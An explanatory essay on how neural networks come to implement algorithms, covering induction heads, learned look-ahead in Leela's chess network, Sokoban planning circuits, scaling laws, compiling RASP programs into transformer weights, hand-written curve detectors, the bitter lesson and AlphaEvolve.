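Transformers trained on few different tasks behaved like the first method and failed on new tasks, while those trained on enough different tasks behaved like ridge regression and also handled new ones. This is surprising because the first method, with a long enough list of known tasks, would still have scored better on the training tasks. The researchers had changed how many different tasks the training prompts came from, but kept the objective the same.

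Later work suggests that other factors matter besides variety. In 2024, Core Francisco Park and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from a limited set of random processes, and described the models' behaviour as a competition between four procedures. Some recall a process from training, and others estimate a new one from the prompt. Which procedure dominated also depended on how long training had lasted and how much of the sequence the model could see.

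The share of number pairs used for training had a similar effect in the grokking experiments, where networks trained on too few pairs only memorised the answers. The training data can also fit more than one rule. Teney and colleagues trained networks on images of digits next to a coloured band, with labels that matched both the digit and the colour. On the same images, some networks relied mostly on the colour and others more on the digit, depending on the activation function and the constant in front of it. Networks whose untrained versions represented the simplest functions tended to use the colour, which is the easier cue. Simplicity bias can therefore lead to a shortcut as well as to good generalisation.

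### Accuracy and the algorithm inside

Guess and check, the random walk and the two theorems about random weights all deal with how often a network is right, or how far off it is. They would give the same result for two networks with equal accuracy but different algorithms, such as the Clock and Pizza networks, which both add perfectly. A complete explanation of why networks generalise could still leave out which of several correct methods a given network uses.

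Madhow and Wang's proof uses a small network hidden inside the large one only to show that many good weight settings exist. A random draw might give a network that produces nearly the same outputs in an entirely different way, and the error bound would still hold.

Yu and Morozov (2026), in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, compared SGD with a method that also uses the curvature of the loss. They trained four kinds of network on MNIST, from 75 random starting points with each method, and kept the 48 runs with the lowest training loss. When they stopped training at the lowest test loss, the two methods did about equally well on new images, but the curvature method's solutions lay further apart than SGD's, and the loss between them rose higher. When training continued, the curvature method reached much lower training losses and did worse on new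 images.

So two networks can get similar scores with different solutions. Different weights don't prove that the algorithms differ, because swapping two units in a layer, together with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not the computation. To find out whether the two methods had produced different algorithms, somebody would have to examine how the networks compute their outputs.

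Raventós's experiment comes closer, since the two methods predict different outputs. But a network whose outputs match ridge regression could calculate them in more than one way, such as solving the equations directly or improving a first guess in several steps. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers changed one ingredient and then examined the network's internals. In the Clock–Pizza dispute, researchers varied the architecture by comparing networks with fixed and ordinary attention. Work on the training procedure showed that the trigonometric method never formed without weight decay. All of these networks are small, and no study has varied the optimiser, the architecture and the data together and identified the algorithm each time.

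### What designers control

Designers choose the optimiser, the architecture and most of the data, and they can use each choice to make some kinds of solution more likely. For example, Power-propagation was designed to produce networks with many weights that engineers can delete with little loss. Pascanu and colleagues show that this earlier method amounts to changing the optimiser so that it scales each weight's update by a power of the weight's size, which means weights near zero hardly move. The method also makes training slower and harder to tune.

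Asking for many weights near zero is much less specific than asking for a method of addition, though. Teney and colleagues found that some activation functions failed on the remainder task with every constant they tried, so matching the complexity of the architecture to the task wasn't enough. They found the constants that did work by training many networks and comparing the results.

In practice, a team that adapts an existing large model can't redesign its architecture and usually didn't select its original training data. It can still choose the optimiser and the new training examples, which is one reason Pascanu and colleagues want researchers to study optimisers more closely.

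Parity shows that control can also fail when the desired algorithm is short and well known. The architecture could represent the algorithm and the data determined it, but training didn't produce it. In the two-weight example, anyone can work out beforehand which solution each training setup will give. Nobody can yet do this for a network of realistic size, so designers have to train the network first and then investigate which algorithm it learned.

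## How does enlarging a trained network differ from giving a fixed algorithm more computing power?

More computing power lets a fixed algorithm carry out more of the same steps, and a programmer can often work out beforehand how much further it will get. Enlarging a neural network usually means training a new one with more weights, and the new network may learn a procedure that the smaller one didn't have. The two cases are still partly alike, because the training method stays the same and the loss falls predictably as the network grows.

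### A chess program with more computing power

A simple chess program tries every legal move, then every legal reply, and so on down to a chosen depth. It scores the positions it reaches with a formula, such as the value of White's pieces minus the value of Black's. Then it works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move.

A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking one half-move (a move by one player) further multiplies the work by about 35. A search four half-moves deep reaches 35⁴, or about 1.5 million, final positions.

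Alpha-beta pruning finds an equally good move with less work. Suppose the program has established that one move keeps White a pawn ahead. It then tries a second move and finds a reply that wins White's queen. The second move can't be better, whatever the other replies lead to, so the program skips them. If it always checks the best moves first, each extra half-move multiplies the work by only the square root of 35, about 5.9. Searching four half-moves ahead then requires evaluating about 2,450 final positions.

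With 1,000 times the computing power, plain search looks about 1.9 half-moves further ahead (log 1,000 / log 35), and search with ideal pruning about 3.9. The steps and the scoring formula stay the same. Anyone can derive these gains in depth from the code without running it, but how many more games the program will win has to be measured.

The strongest chess engines combine a hand-written search with trained networks. In Leela Chess Zero (Leela), a network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search decides which lines to examine. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) compared engines in a tournament. Leela's best rating without search was 2418 Elo, the usual measure of playing strength. With 400 steps of search, its rating was 2858. A player with that much of a lead should score about 93% of the points against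 the weaker player.

### A copying rule that needs a second layer

A transformer with two attention layers can learn a copying rule that an ordinary one-layer transformer doesn't. The rule is that if token A was followed by token B earlier in the text, and A appears again, B is likely to come next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies the attention heads responsible, called induction heads.

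Take the sequence "red cup blue hat red", with each word as one token. The rule predicts "cup", and the network gets there as follows:

1. A head in the first layer copies into each position the identity of the token before it. The position of "cup" now also holds "after red", and the position of "hat" holds "after blue".
2. A head in the second layer, working at the final "red", looks for a position that holds "after red". It finds "cup" and raises the score of that word.

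The rule works for any tokens, including random sequences that never occurred in training, so it isn't a stored table of common word pairs.

Attention compares what two positions hold. At the start, the position of "cup" holds only the word itself and its place in the sequence, so nothing connects it to "red". One layer has to make that connection before another can use it, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) also explains. Widening a single layer is a poor substitute for adding a second. Clayton Sanford, Daniel Hsu and Matus Telgarsky proved in 2024 that a one-layer transformer would have to be exponentially larger than a two-layer one to do this task.

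Copying requires two layers only in the standard architecture. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a head could match against a mixture of each token and the one before it. One-layer models then made the improvement they had otherwise missed.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 transformers through training. It measured how well a model used earlier text by comparing its loss on the 500th token of a passage with its loss on the 50th. The difference was less than 0.15 at first, rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the passage as near its start. Induction heads formed in the same window, which for large models was 1% to 2% of training. The change was big enough to leave a visible bump in the overall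 loss curve.

When Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small models without MLPs, almost all of this benefit disappeared. They did not run this test on large models, where their evidence was that the two changes happened together, sometimes measured at just 15 points in training. Something else that formed at the same time might explain part of the improvement. The final value of about 0.4 was similar across model sizes, so once a network had the mechanism, making it larger didn't increase this benefit.

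Later studies support the basic mechanism but show that it isn't the only way to copy. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) reports the same two-layer circuit in a small network trained on a simple matching task, where it appeared in a single phase of learning. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Feucht, Todd and colleagues found additional heads that copy whole words instead of single tokens. When they removed the token-level heads, models paraphrased passages that they would otherwise have repeated exactly. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes networks whose designers built in a copying mechanism. On repeated random sequences of 128 tokens, these networks copied better than ordinary ones and had 4 induction heads instead of 13 to 15.

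So adding a layer can make a new procedure available, whereas the chess program would still compare moves and replies however much computing power it had. With most enlargements, it is harder to tell whether a new procedure has become available than in the step from one layer to two, because the smaller network already has many layers and nobody has a list of what it can do.

### Chess without a search program

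Ruoss and colleagues tested how well a network can play chess without a search program. They used Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that uses search, to rate the legal moves in positions from 10 million human games, which gave 15.3 billion ratings. They then trained transformers to predict these ratings and had them play the move with the highest predicted rating.

| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
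|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 9 million weights | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer with 136 million weights | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer with 270 million weights | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, as used to rate the moves | 2711 | 99.8% |

The largest network reached grandmaster level in fast online chess games against people. It couldn't have memorized the answers to its test puzzles, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data. But roughly doubling the network's size, from 136 million to 270 million weights, added only 40 Elo points, and Ruoss and colleagues suspect that closing the gap to Stockfish may take a better architecture or training method rather than more scale.

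These scores don't tell us whether the larger networks look further ahead, recognise more patterns, or do the same things more accurately.

### Look-ahead inside Leela

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the internal workings of one of Leela's networks with the tree search switched off. The network has 15 layers and 109 million weights, and each of the 64 squares is a token in its input. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a smaller version did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4.

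If the network works out this line before choosing the knight move, information about h4 should affect its choice. The researchers tested this with activation patching, replacing the network's activations at one square at a time with those from a slightly altered position. Across the puzzles, patching the square of the player's second move in the line (h4 in the example) in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct move by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive of the 61 squares without an obvious role reduced the log odds by only 0.55.

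They also found an attention head that carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the immediate move. Deleting a single connection in this head, one of about 1.5 million attention values in the network, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple classifier trained on the network's internal values predicted the later move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of classifier reached only 15% on a network with random weights, so the classifier wasn't solving the puzzles itself.

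This is good evidence of look-ahead, but Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play at a time and chose positions where look-ahead was likely. They didn't show that the network compares several lines, as a search does. The network had learned from the results of an earlier model's tree search, and this training might have favoured look-ahead, although nobody specified how the network should reproduce those results.

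Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of moves up to the seventh half-move, though the signal was weak by then. Disturbing the squares of one promising line often made the network choose another, which suggests that it had processed both. The attention head identified by Jenner and colleagues mattered most when the opponent immediately captured the piece that had moved, and much less in other positions. The network may therefore have several specialised routines instead of one general search.

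The strongest case against calling this a search comes from positions where the network goes wrong. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, skipped the later layers and read off the move the network would choose at each stage. They found 8,648 puzzles where a middle layer favoured the correct move and the final output did not, whereas a program that had found a forced checkmate by alpha-beta search would play it. The signs of look-ahead were still present, but the late layers had shifted towards safer moves. Adjusting the internal values to counter that preference recovered 71.7% of the solutions.

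Stopping a network early also differs from stopping a search early. An alpha-beta search with less time gives the result of a shallower search. After 11 of its 15 layers, Leela's network played at 1082 Elo, against 2268 for the whole network, and its ranking of the moves had almost nothing in common with the final one. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since nobody trained the middle layers to choose moves. But Sandmann and colleagues report that the early layers favour simple captures and later ones favour checks, which doesn't look like a search getting steadily deeper.

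A newer and stronger Leela network has similar weaknesses. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a position where White can give checkmate at once with the queen. The network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%, whereas the simplest search program would have found the checkmate by trying each legal move. The researchers traced the mistake to units that gave too much weight to defending one of White's pawns. They also found largely separate internal pathways for different candidate moves, which fits Cruz's evidence that the network handles several lines at once.

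### Plans in a box-pushing game

The best description of a learned planning procedure comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a maze onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible. The most-studied network has about 1.3 million weights and learned by trial and error. It got a reward for each box on a target, a larger reward for finishing, and a small penalty for every step. Nobody gave it a search routine or rules for predicting what a push would do.

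*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) found that simple classifiers could decode planned box movements from the network's internal values at each square. Changing these values also changed the network's moves. The plans seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then traced much of the procedure to the weights. Some internal values stand for a direction at a particular square. A high "right" value means that a box arriving there will be pushed to the right. The plan develops like this:

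- Filters start short paths at boxes and targets.
- Other filters extend each path square by square, and turn it when it can't go straight on.
- Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a path and remove its last few steps.
- If two paths compete for the same box, the one with the higher values suppresses the other.

Wiping the stored values in the 59 channels that hold paths cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while wiping the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Four other networks trained from different random starts had the same main components. The researchers also used what they had learned to change the procedure. Multiplying the path-extending filters by 1.4 enabled a network trained on 10×10 boards to solve a 40×40 puzzle.

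Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) had been more doubtful. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, they found a plan that predicted box movements about 50 steps ahead, but no sign that the network assigned values to alternative plans and compared them. They concluded, with low confidence, that it didn't search explicitly. The competition between paths found in 2025 provides part of the missing evidence, since it selects between alternatives. It still differs from a textbook search because the values don't measure path length. Short paths tend to win because they connect to the target sooner.

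### Training is a fixed algorithm too

There is a reasonable objection to all this emphasis on new procedures. People do write the training algorithm, and when they enlarge a network they run much the same algorithm with more weights, data and computing power. The result is also predictable in one important respect. Researchers can train a series of small models, fit a curve to their losses, and forecast the loss of a much larger one. Such curves are called scaling laws, and a common form is

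L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. In 2022, a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. Others who fitted the same data again got somewhat different numbers from the same formula.

For a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, these values give a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. With ten times as many weights and the same data, the middle term falls from 0.084 to 0.038, and the loss falls to about 1.89. Each further tenfold increase in weights divides the middle term by about 2.2.

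This resembles chess, where each thousandfold increase in computing power adds about the same number of half-moves to the search. But the computation needed for each extra half-move follows from the code, while the numbers in a scaling law come from measurements and might not hold outside the measured range. Also, search depth measures how far a known procedure has gone, whereas a scaling law predicts loss, which is an average over all the text the model predicts. We can't tell from the loss which procedures produced it, since two networks can reach equally low losses with different internal mechanisms, as the modular addition networks do.

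A new ability can also be needed too rarely to noticeably change the average loss. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a certain kind of sum. If a model raises the probability it gives these tokens from 1% to 99%, its loss on them falls by about 4.6, but its average loss falls by only 0.000046. That is about a thousandth of the improvement from the tenfold increase in weights. Induction heads were visible in the loss because repeated text is common, but Olsson and colleagues point out that an ability such as arithmetic would hardly show up.

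### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small language models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent, and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the results of smaller models.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the way people scored the tasks. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If mistakes are independent, a steady improvement on single tokens looks sudden when whole answers are scored:

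| Accuracy on each token | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Schaeffer and his co-authors showed that several reported jumps in ability became gradual when they gave credit for partly correct answers. This is a strong argument against treating every jump as evidence of a new mechanism. It also means forecasters can track a gradual measure in small models. But someone who needs a fully correct answer still sees the sudden change, and may not know which partial measure to follow before the ability exists.

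It doesn't explain every case either. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that performance on some tasks stayed near chance until a model's loss fell below a certain level, even when they used gradual measures. Models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well, so loss helps predict abilities once someone has observed the threshold, but the scaling law alone doesn't give that threshold.

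The dispute is mostly about scores, which can change smoothly or suddenly whether or not the mechanism does. The grokking network's test accuracy jumped, although its trigonometric circuit had been forming for thousands of steps. Induction heads formed quickly even on measures that can register gradual change. Each change happened during the training of a single network, so neither settles how abruptly abilities appear from one model size to the next. They do show that new mechanisms can form while the loss curve stays smooth, and that researchers need to know what to measure inside the network to anticipate them.

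### Running a learned procedure for longer

Reasoning models fall between the two cases. Developers train these language models, usually by rewarding correct answers, to write out intermediate steps before giving an answer. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input for the next one, so the model applies the same weights again for each token. If a model has 60 layers and writes 1,000 tokens, the calculation behind its answer can pass through up to 60,000 layers in sequence instead of 60.

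Such a model's weights don't change when it gets more time, so in that way it is like the chess program. OpenAI reported in 2024 that o1, its first model of this kind, became steadily more accurate on competition mathematics as it used more computing power on each answer. But training determined what the model does with each step, including whether it checks its work and when it stops. Nobody can work out from the code how much another thousand tokens will help, and a mistake the model writes down early can lead to more mistakes later.

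The Sokoban network is a small example whose internals researchers have studied. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues made it process the opening position for six extra steps before its first move. It then solved 4.7% more puzzles, and its internal plans became longer and more accurate. Beyond 16 extra steps, its success rate fell slightly. The network had also learned to walk in circles before pushing a box, which gave it more time to compute, and its plans changed 60% faster while it circled.

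Bush and colleagues found that the network began to benefit from extra steps at the same stage of training as its internal plans appeared. Alpha-beta search can use extra time as soon as it is written, while a network must first learn a procedure that benefits from running longer. Developers can therefore improve a reasoning model not only by giving it more time with its existing weights, which is like buying a faster computer, but also by training it further to make better use of that time.

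## Can people write the algorithm themselves?

People can write an algorithm directly into a network's weights if they can state its steps. They have done this for counting, sorting, matching brackets and detecting curves, but nobody has produced a competitive language model or image classifier this way. In larger systems, people usually write some parts and leave the rest to training, or they have a machine search for a program that people can read.

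### Compiling a program into weights

Researchers often designed early neural networks by hand, and the link between the weights and what the network could do was clear, as *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) notes. Filling in a transformer's large matrices by hand is much more awkward. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, made it easier to plan such a network by introducing RASP, a small programming language whose operations match the parts of a transformer:

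- Elementwise operations calculate a new value at each position from the values already there, as an MLP does.
- "Select" marks which positions each position should look at, and "aggregate" averages the values found there. Together they do the work of an attention head.

This program, slightly simplified, calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x       = 1 if the token is "x", otherwise 0
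prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

For the input "xacx", the first line gives 1, 0, 0, 1. The second selects, for each position, that position and everything before it. The third averages the first line's values over those selections, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 2/4.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. It works out which values each line can produce, translates the lines separately into MLPs and attention heads, puts these in a workable order, and fills in the matrices. In the compiled version of this program, an MLP acts as a lookup table that outputs 1 for "x" and 0 for anything else. One attention head then averages these outputs by giving equal weight to every position so far. Of the 14 numbers the network holds at each position, twelve describe the input and the other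 two are is_x and frac_prevs, so a reader can find each variable in its own place.

Tracr's basic sorting program places each number by counting how many others are smaller, like the method that failed on 5, 5, 2. Lindner and colleagues handle repeated numbers by adding a small multiple of each number's position to the number itself, so the two 5s are no longer equal. A programmer can see the problem and the fix in the code.

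Giving every variable a separate place keeps the networks neat but wastes space. When Lindner and colleagues compressed their networks using gradient descent, compression removed unnecessary variables and packed less important ones into shared dimensions. This made the networks more like learned ones and harder to read.

People can also write a program and train a network to imitate it. Weiss and colleagues wrote one that counts, for each token, how many different tokens occur as often as that one. They trained a two-layer transformer on the correct answers and on the attention patterns that the program implied. The transformer reached 99.9% accuracy, and its attention patterns were close to the intended ones.

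Another approach restricts the network so tightly that software can convert it into readable code after training. *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2024) describes one such design, called Transformer Programs. These networks have trouble with long inputs and with finding concise programs, according to *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024).

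### Curve detectors written by hand

Rewriting part of a trained network is a harder test, because the result can be compared with the original. The image classifier InceptionV1 has a family of units that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each unit at a different orientation. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) give seven arguments in *Zoom In* that these units detect curves. For the last, they set all the weights of a new network by hand to do the same thing.

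*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reported the full reconstruction. The early layers detect fine stripes at various angles. Later layers combine these into rough lines, then into lines and early curves, and finally into curves. A curve unit has strong positive weights from earlier line and curve units arranged along the shape it detects, so it responds when they are active in the right places.

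The learned circuit has around 50,000 weights, but people didn't have to type in each weight to write their own version. Olah says in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that a small Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of units across five layers. The program could be short because many of the units are rotated copies of one another.

The hand-written units responded to artificial curves of many radii and orientations roughly as the learned ones did. They handled colours and textures less well. Neel Nanda writes in *200 COP in MI*, a list of open research problems, that inserting the hand-written units into InceptionV1 mostly recovered its original performance. He gives no figure, and the list includes the question of how much performance a hand-written version can recover. The reconstruction is strong evidence that the researchers understood the main mechanism, but it isn't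 a full substitute for the learned part. Olah and colleagues say that the learned circuit has many smaller weights whose role they don't understand.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found curve detectors in the original network that the hand-written copy was not based on. It used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a layer's values into many separate features, and found the additional detectors in the gaps between the known orientations. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) argues that both the network's units and these features are parts of a single continuous representation of a curve's angle. If so, the hand-written version reproduced the responses but did not fully capture how the network organises them.

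### Why nobody writes a language model this way

The main obstacle is that nobody can state the steps for a task like deciding whether a film review is sarcastic, although a programmer can define "the fraction of tokens that are x". Weiss and colleagues don't expect anyone to implement a strong language model or translation system in RASP. Better compilers won't help, because a compiler needs a program to start from.

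Larger networks are harder to write by hand. The larger *DeepSeek-V4* model has 32 million times as many weights as the curve circuit, and probably few of its parts are rotated copies of one another. The curve researchers also learned from a trained network that already had a good design, so their success doesn't show that people could have invented the whole classifier.

### The bitter lesson

The computer scientist Rich Sutton thinks it is usually a mistake to build human knowledge into AI systems. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Building in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researchers, but the system later stops improving, and a method that makes better use of cheaper computing power overtakes it. He names search and learning as two kinds of method that keep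 benefiting from more computation.

His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, which had a well-documented turning point in 2012. Before then, many vision systems relied on hand-designed features such as David Lowe's SIFT. SIFT finds distinctive points in an image and divides the area around each into a 4×4 grid. In each square, it records how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions, which gives 128 numbers per point. Lowe chose these steps so that a program could recognise an object after it had moved, turned or changed size.

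In the 2012 ImageNet contest, programs had five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a photograph belonged to. The runner-up combined SIFT with other hand-designed features and trained a classifier on them. All five of its guesses were wrong for 26.2% of the photographs. AlexNet, the network entered by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, learned its features from the pixels. Its error rate was 16.4% when trained only on the contest's images and 15.3% with extra ones. Similar networks soon dominated the contest, and by 2017 most of them were more than 95% accurate, according to The Register (2019).

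Sutton's lesson is compatible with hand-specified algorithms. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 ran a search that people had written, and Sutton counts it as a success for his side. He objects to building in what people know about chess or vision, because the world is endlessly complex. He thinks researchers should write only the methods that can discover this complexity.

### What people still choose

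The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He connects Sutton's view with a belief common among newcomers to AI, that learning networks and huge amounts of computing power are better than any specially designed structure. But people designed AlexNet's structure to slide the same filters across the whole image, an operation called convolution, because an object can appear anywhere in a photograph.

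This choice greatly reduces how much the network has to store and learn. AlexNet's first layer applies its filters at 3,025 positions but stores only about 35,000 weights. With separate weights at each position, it would need about 105 million and would have to learn to detect the same edge 3,025 times. Sutton acknowledges that modern vision networks use convolution and certain invariances, though he treats these as minimal.

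Later results partly support Sutton even in image recognition. In 2020 a Google team cut photographs into patches and gave them to a transformer, which has much less knowledge of images built in. It did worse than convolutional networks after training on about a million photographs, but better after training on 300 million. So convolution was most valuable when data were scarce. People still chose the transformer, the patches, the training objective and the labels. *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* (DeLong, 2025) accepts that Sutton's lesson has continued to hold, and asks which problems are similar enough to search and learning for it to apply.

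### Combining rules with learning

Advocates of hybrid systems, such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, want to use explicit rules for some of the reasoning. A rule like "add x and y" works for every x and y, while a network trained on some values may fail on others, as the parity networks did on longer strings. People can also inspect or correct one rule without retraining the whole system. Advocates usually propose using learning for perception and suggestions, and rules for steps that must be exact.

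Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry 2 uses a language model to generate extra points and lines for a geometry diagram, and a hand-written deduction engine to work out what follows from them. In 2025 its developers reported that it had solved 42 of 50 geometry problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads, compared with 27 for the first version. Each deduction follows a stated rule, so a person or another program can check it. Nobody can tell why the model generated a particular point, but a bad one only wastes time, because it can't make a false proof pass.

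In July 2025, however, general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of that year's six Olympiad problems without a separate deduction engine. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language, so human experts had to grade them. These results weaken the argument that hybrids are needed because learning alone can't reason. The better case for hybrids is now that their answers are easier to check.

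A neural network can also be a rule-based system. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* presents a language for production systems, which are sets of if-then rules, and compiles programs written in it into a transformer. The transformer carries out the symbolic rules with ordinary attention and multiplication.

### A written search around a learned evaluator

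AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined a hand-written tree search with learned networks, much as the chess engine Leela does. Stockfish's developers also added a small evaluation network in 2020, and by early 2024 they had removed the old hand-written scoring formula but kept the search.

In such a system, a person can read in the search record which moves the program considered, which reply it expected and what score it gave the final position. If the program loses, they can often find the position it misjudged, but they can't read why the network gave that position its score. The network may also look ahead on its own, as Leela's does, and the search record doesn't show this.

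### Building in a symmetry

Sometimes people know a property that the right answer must have, even though they can't write the steps for finding it. Suppose a photograph and its mirror image should always get the same score. Let f be any trained network, and define a new one by

g(x) = (f(x) + f(mirror of x)) / 2

Mirroring the input only swaps the two terms, so g gives an image and its mirror image the same score, whatever the weights of f. Designers use more elaborate versions for molecules, where rotating a molecule should rotate the predicted forces with it.

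People can tell from such a design that one property holds for every input, which no amount of testing could establish, but they can't tell how the network calculates the score. Designers sometimes give up this guarantee. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, had rotational symmetry built into part of its structure. For AlphaFold 3, in 2024, DeepMind left this out and trained the network on randomly rotated examples instead.

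### Programs that a machine writes

The last route is to have a machine search for readable code, as GPT-5 did when it found a program for parity. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, does this on a larger scale. A person supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any proposed solution. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the loop that follows:

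1. The system picks programs from its database and puts them into prompts.
2. Language models propose changes to the code.
3. The system compiles the new programs, and the evaluator scores them.
4. The best correct programs go back into the database, which also keeps some variety so that the search doesn't settle too early on one idea.

The textbook method for multiplying two 4×4 tables of numbers needs 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 tables with 7 multiplications instead of 8. Applying it twice multiplies 4×4 tables with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 when the entries are complex numbers. Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic soon published a method that also needs 48 but works without complex numbers.

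AlphaEvolve also wrote a short function for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Google says the function recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. Google's engineers preferred it to one based on a trained network, partly because they could read it, debug it and predict what it would do.

That function doesn't fit neatly into either the hand-specified or the learned category, because no person chose its steps and they run as ordinary code rather than in a network's weights. A machine can therefore find an algorithm that people can read, and engineers can check the code without knowing how the language model came up with it. But people can sometimes read code without understanding it. For example, anyone can verify that the 48 multiplications give the right table without learning why 48 are enough.

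*CodeEvolve* (2025) presents a similar open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. It also beat two other open systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on 6 of 9 problems. The second comparison is fairer because all three systems ran with matched settings and budgets, while the AlphaEvolve figures came from its developers' own reports. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve, tested on 67 mathematical problems, matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several.

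People still do much of the work. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that would guide AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. If the task is to pack circles into a square, and the evaluator ignores tiny overlaps to allow for rounding, the search may favour programs that overlap the circles slightly everywhere. A person can spot this in the code and correct the evaluator. For a task such as giving good medical advice, nobody knows how to write an evaluator that could reliably score millions of candidate programs, so this kind of search has had most of its success in mathematics, scheduling and making code faster.

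## How completely can a trained network's algorithm be recovered?

Researchers have recovered almost the whole algorithm in a few networks with at most a few dozen weights. In larger networks they have recovered parts of it, usually for one narrow behaviour at a time. Nobody has come close to recovering everything that a large language model does. How complete a recovery appears also depends on the test, because an explanation that passes an easy test can fail a harder one.

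### Tests of an explanation

Five tests are common. They get harder in roughly this order:

1. **Naming parts.** Someone states what a unit or group of units represents, such as the waves in the modular addition network.
2. **Predicting behaviour on new inputs.** The Pizza formula predicts that nearly opposite pairs of numbers will cause the most errors.
3. **Predicting the effect of an intervention.** If a network adds using five frequencies, deleting them should ruin its accuracy.
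4. **Replacing a part.** The hand-written curve detectors took the place of learned ones in InceptionV1.
5. **Proving a bound on performance.** Someone uses the explanation to prove that the network is right on, say, at least 95% of inputs, without running it on all of them.

The order isn't strict. A second network trained to imitate a part could replace it without anybody knowing how either one works. Running a network on every possible input proves how accurate it is but doesn't explain how it works. So replacement is good evidence of understanding only if a person wrote the new part and understands it, and a proof is good evidence only if it is much shorter than checking every input.

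### A chip whose design is known

It is hard to judge a method of analysis on a system that nobody understands. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tested neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, a chip whose design is completely known to engineers. They simulated all 3,510 transistors and every wire as the chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

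They first removed one transistor at a time. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 mattered for only some of the games. The transistors carry out simple functions, such as adding two bits, that are not specific to any game, so it would be a mistake to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor" because only Donkey Kong stopped without it.

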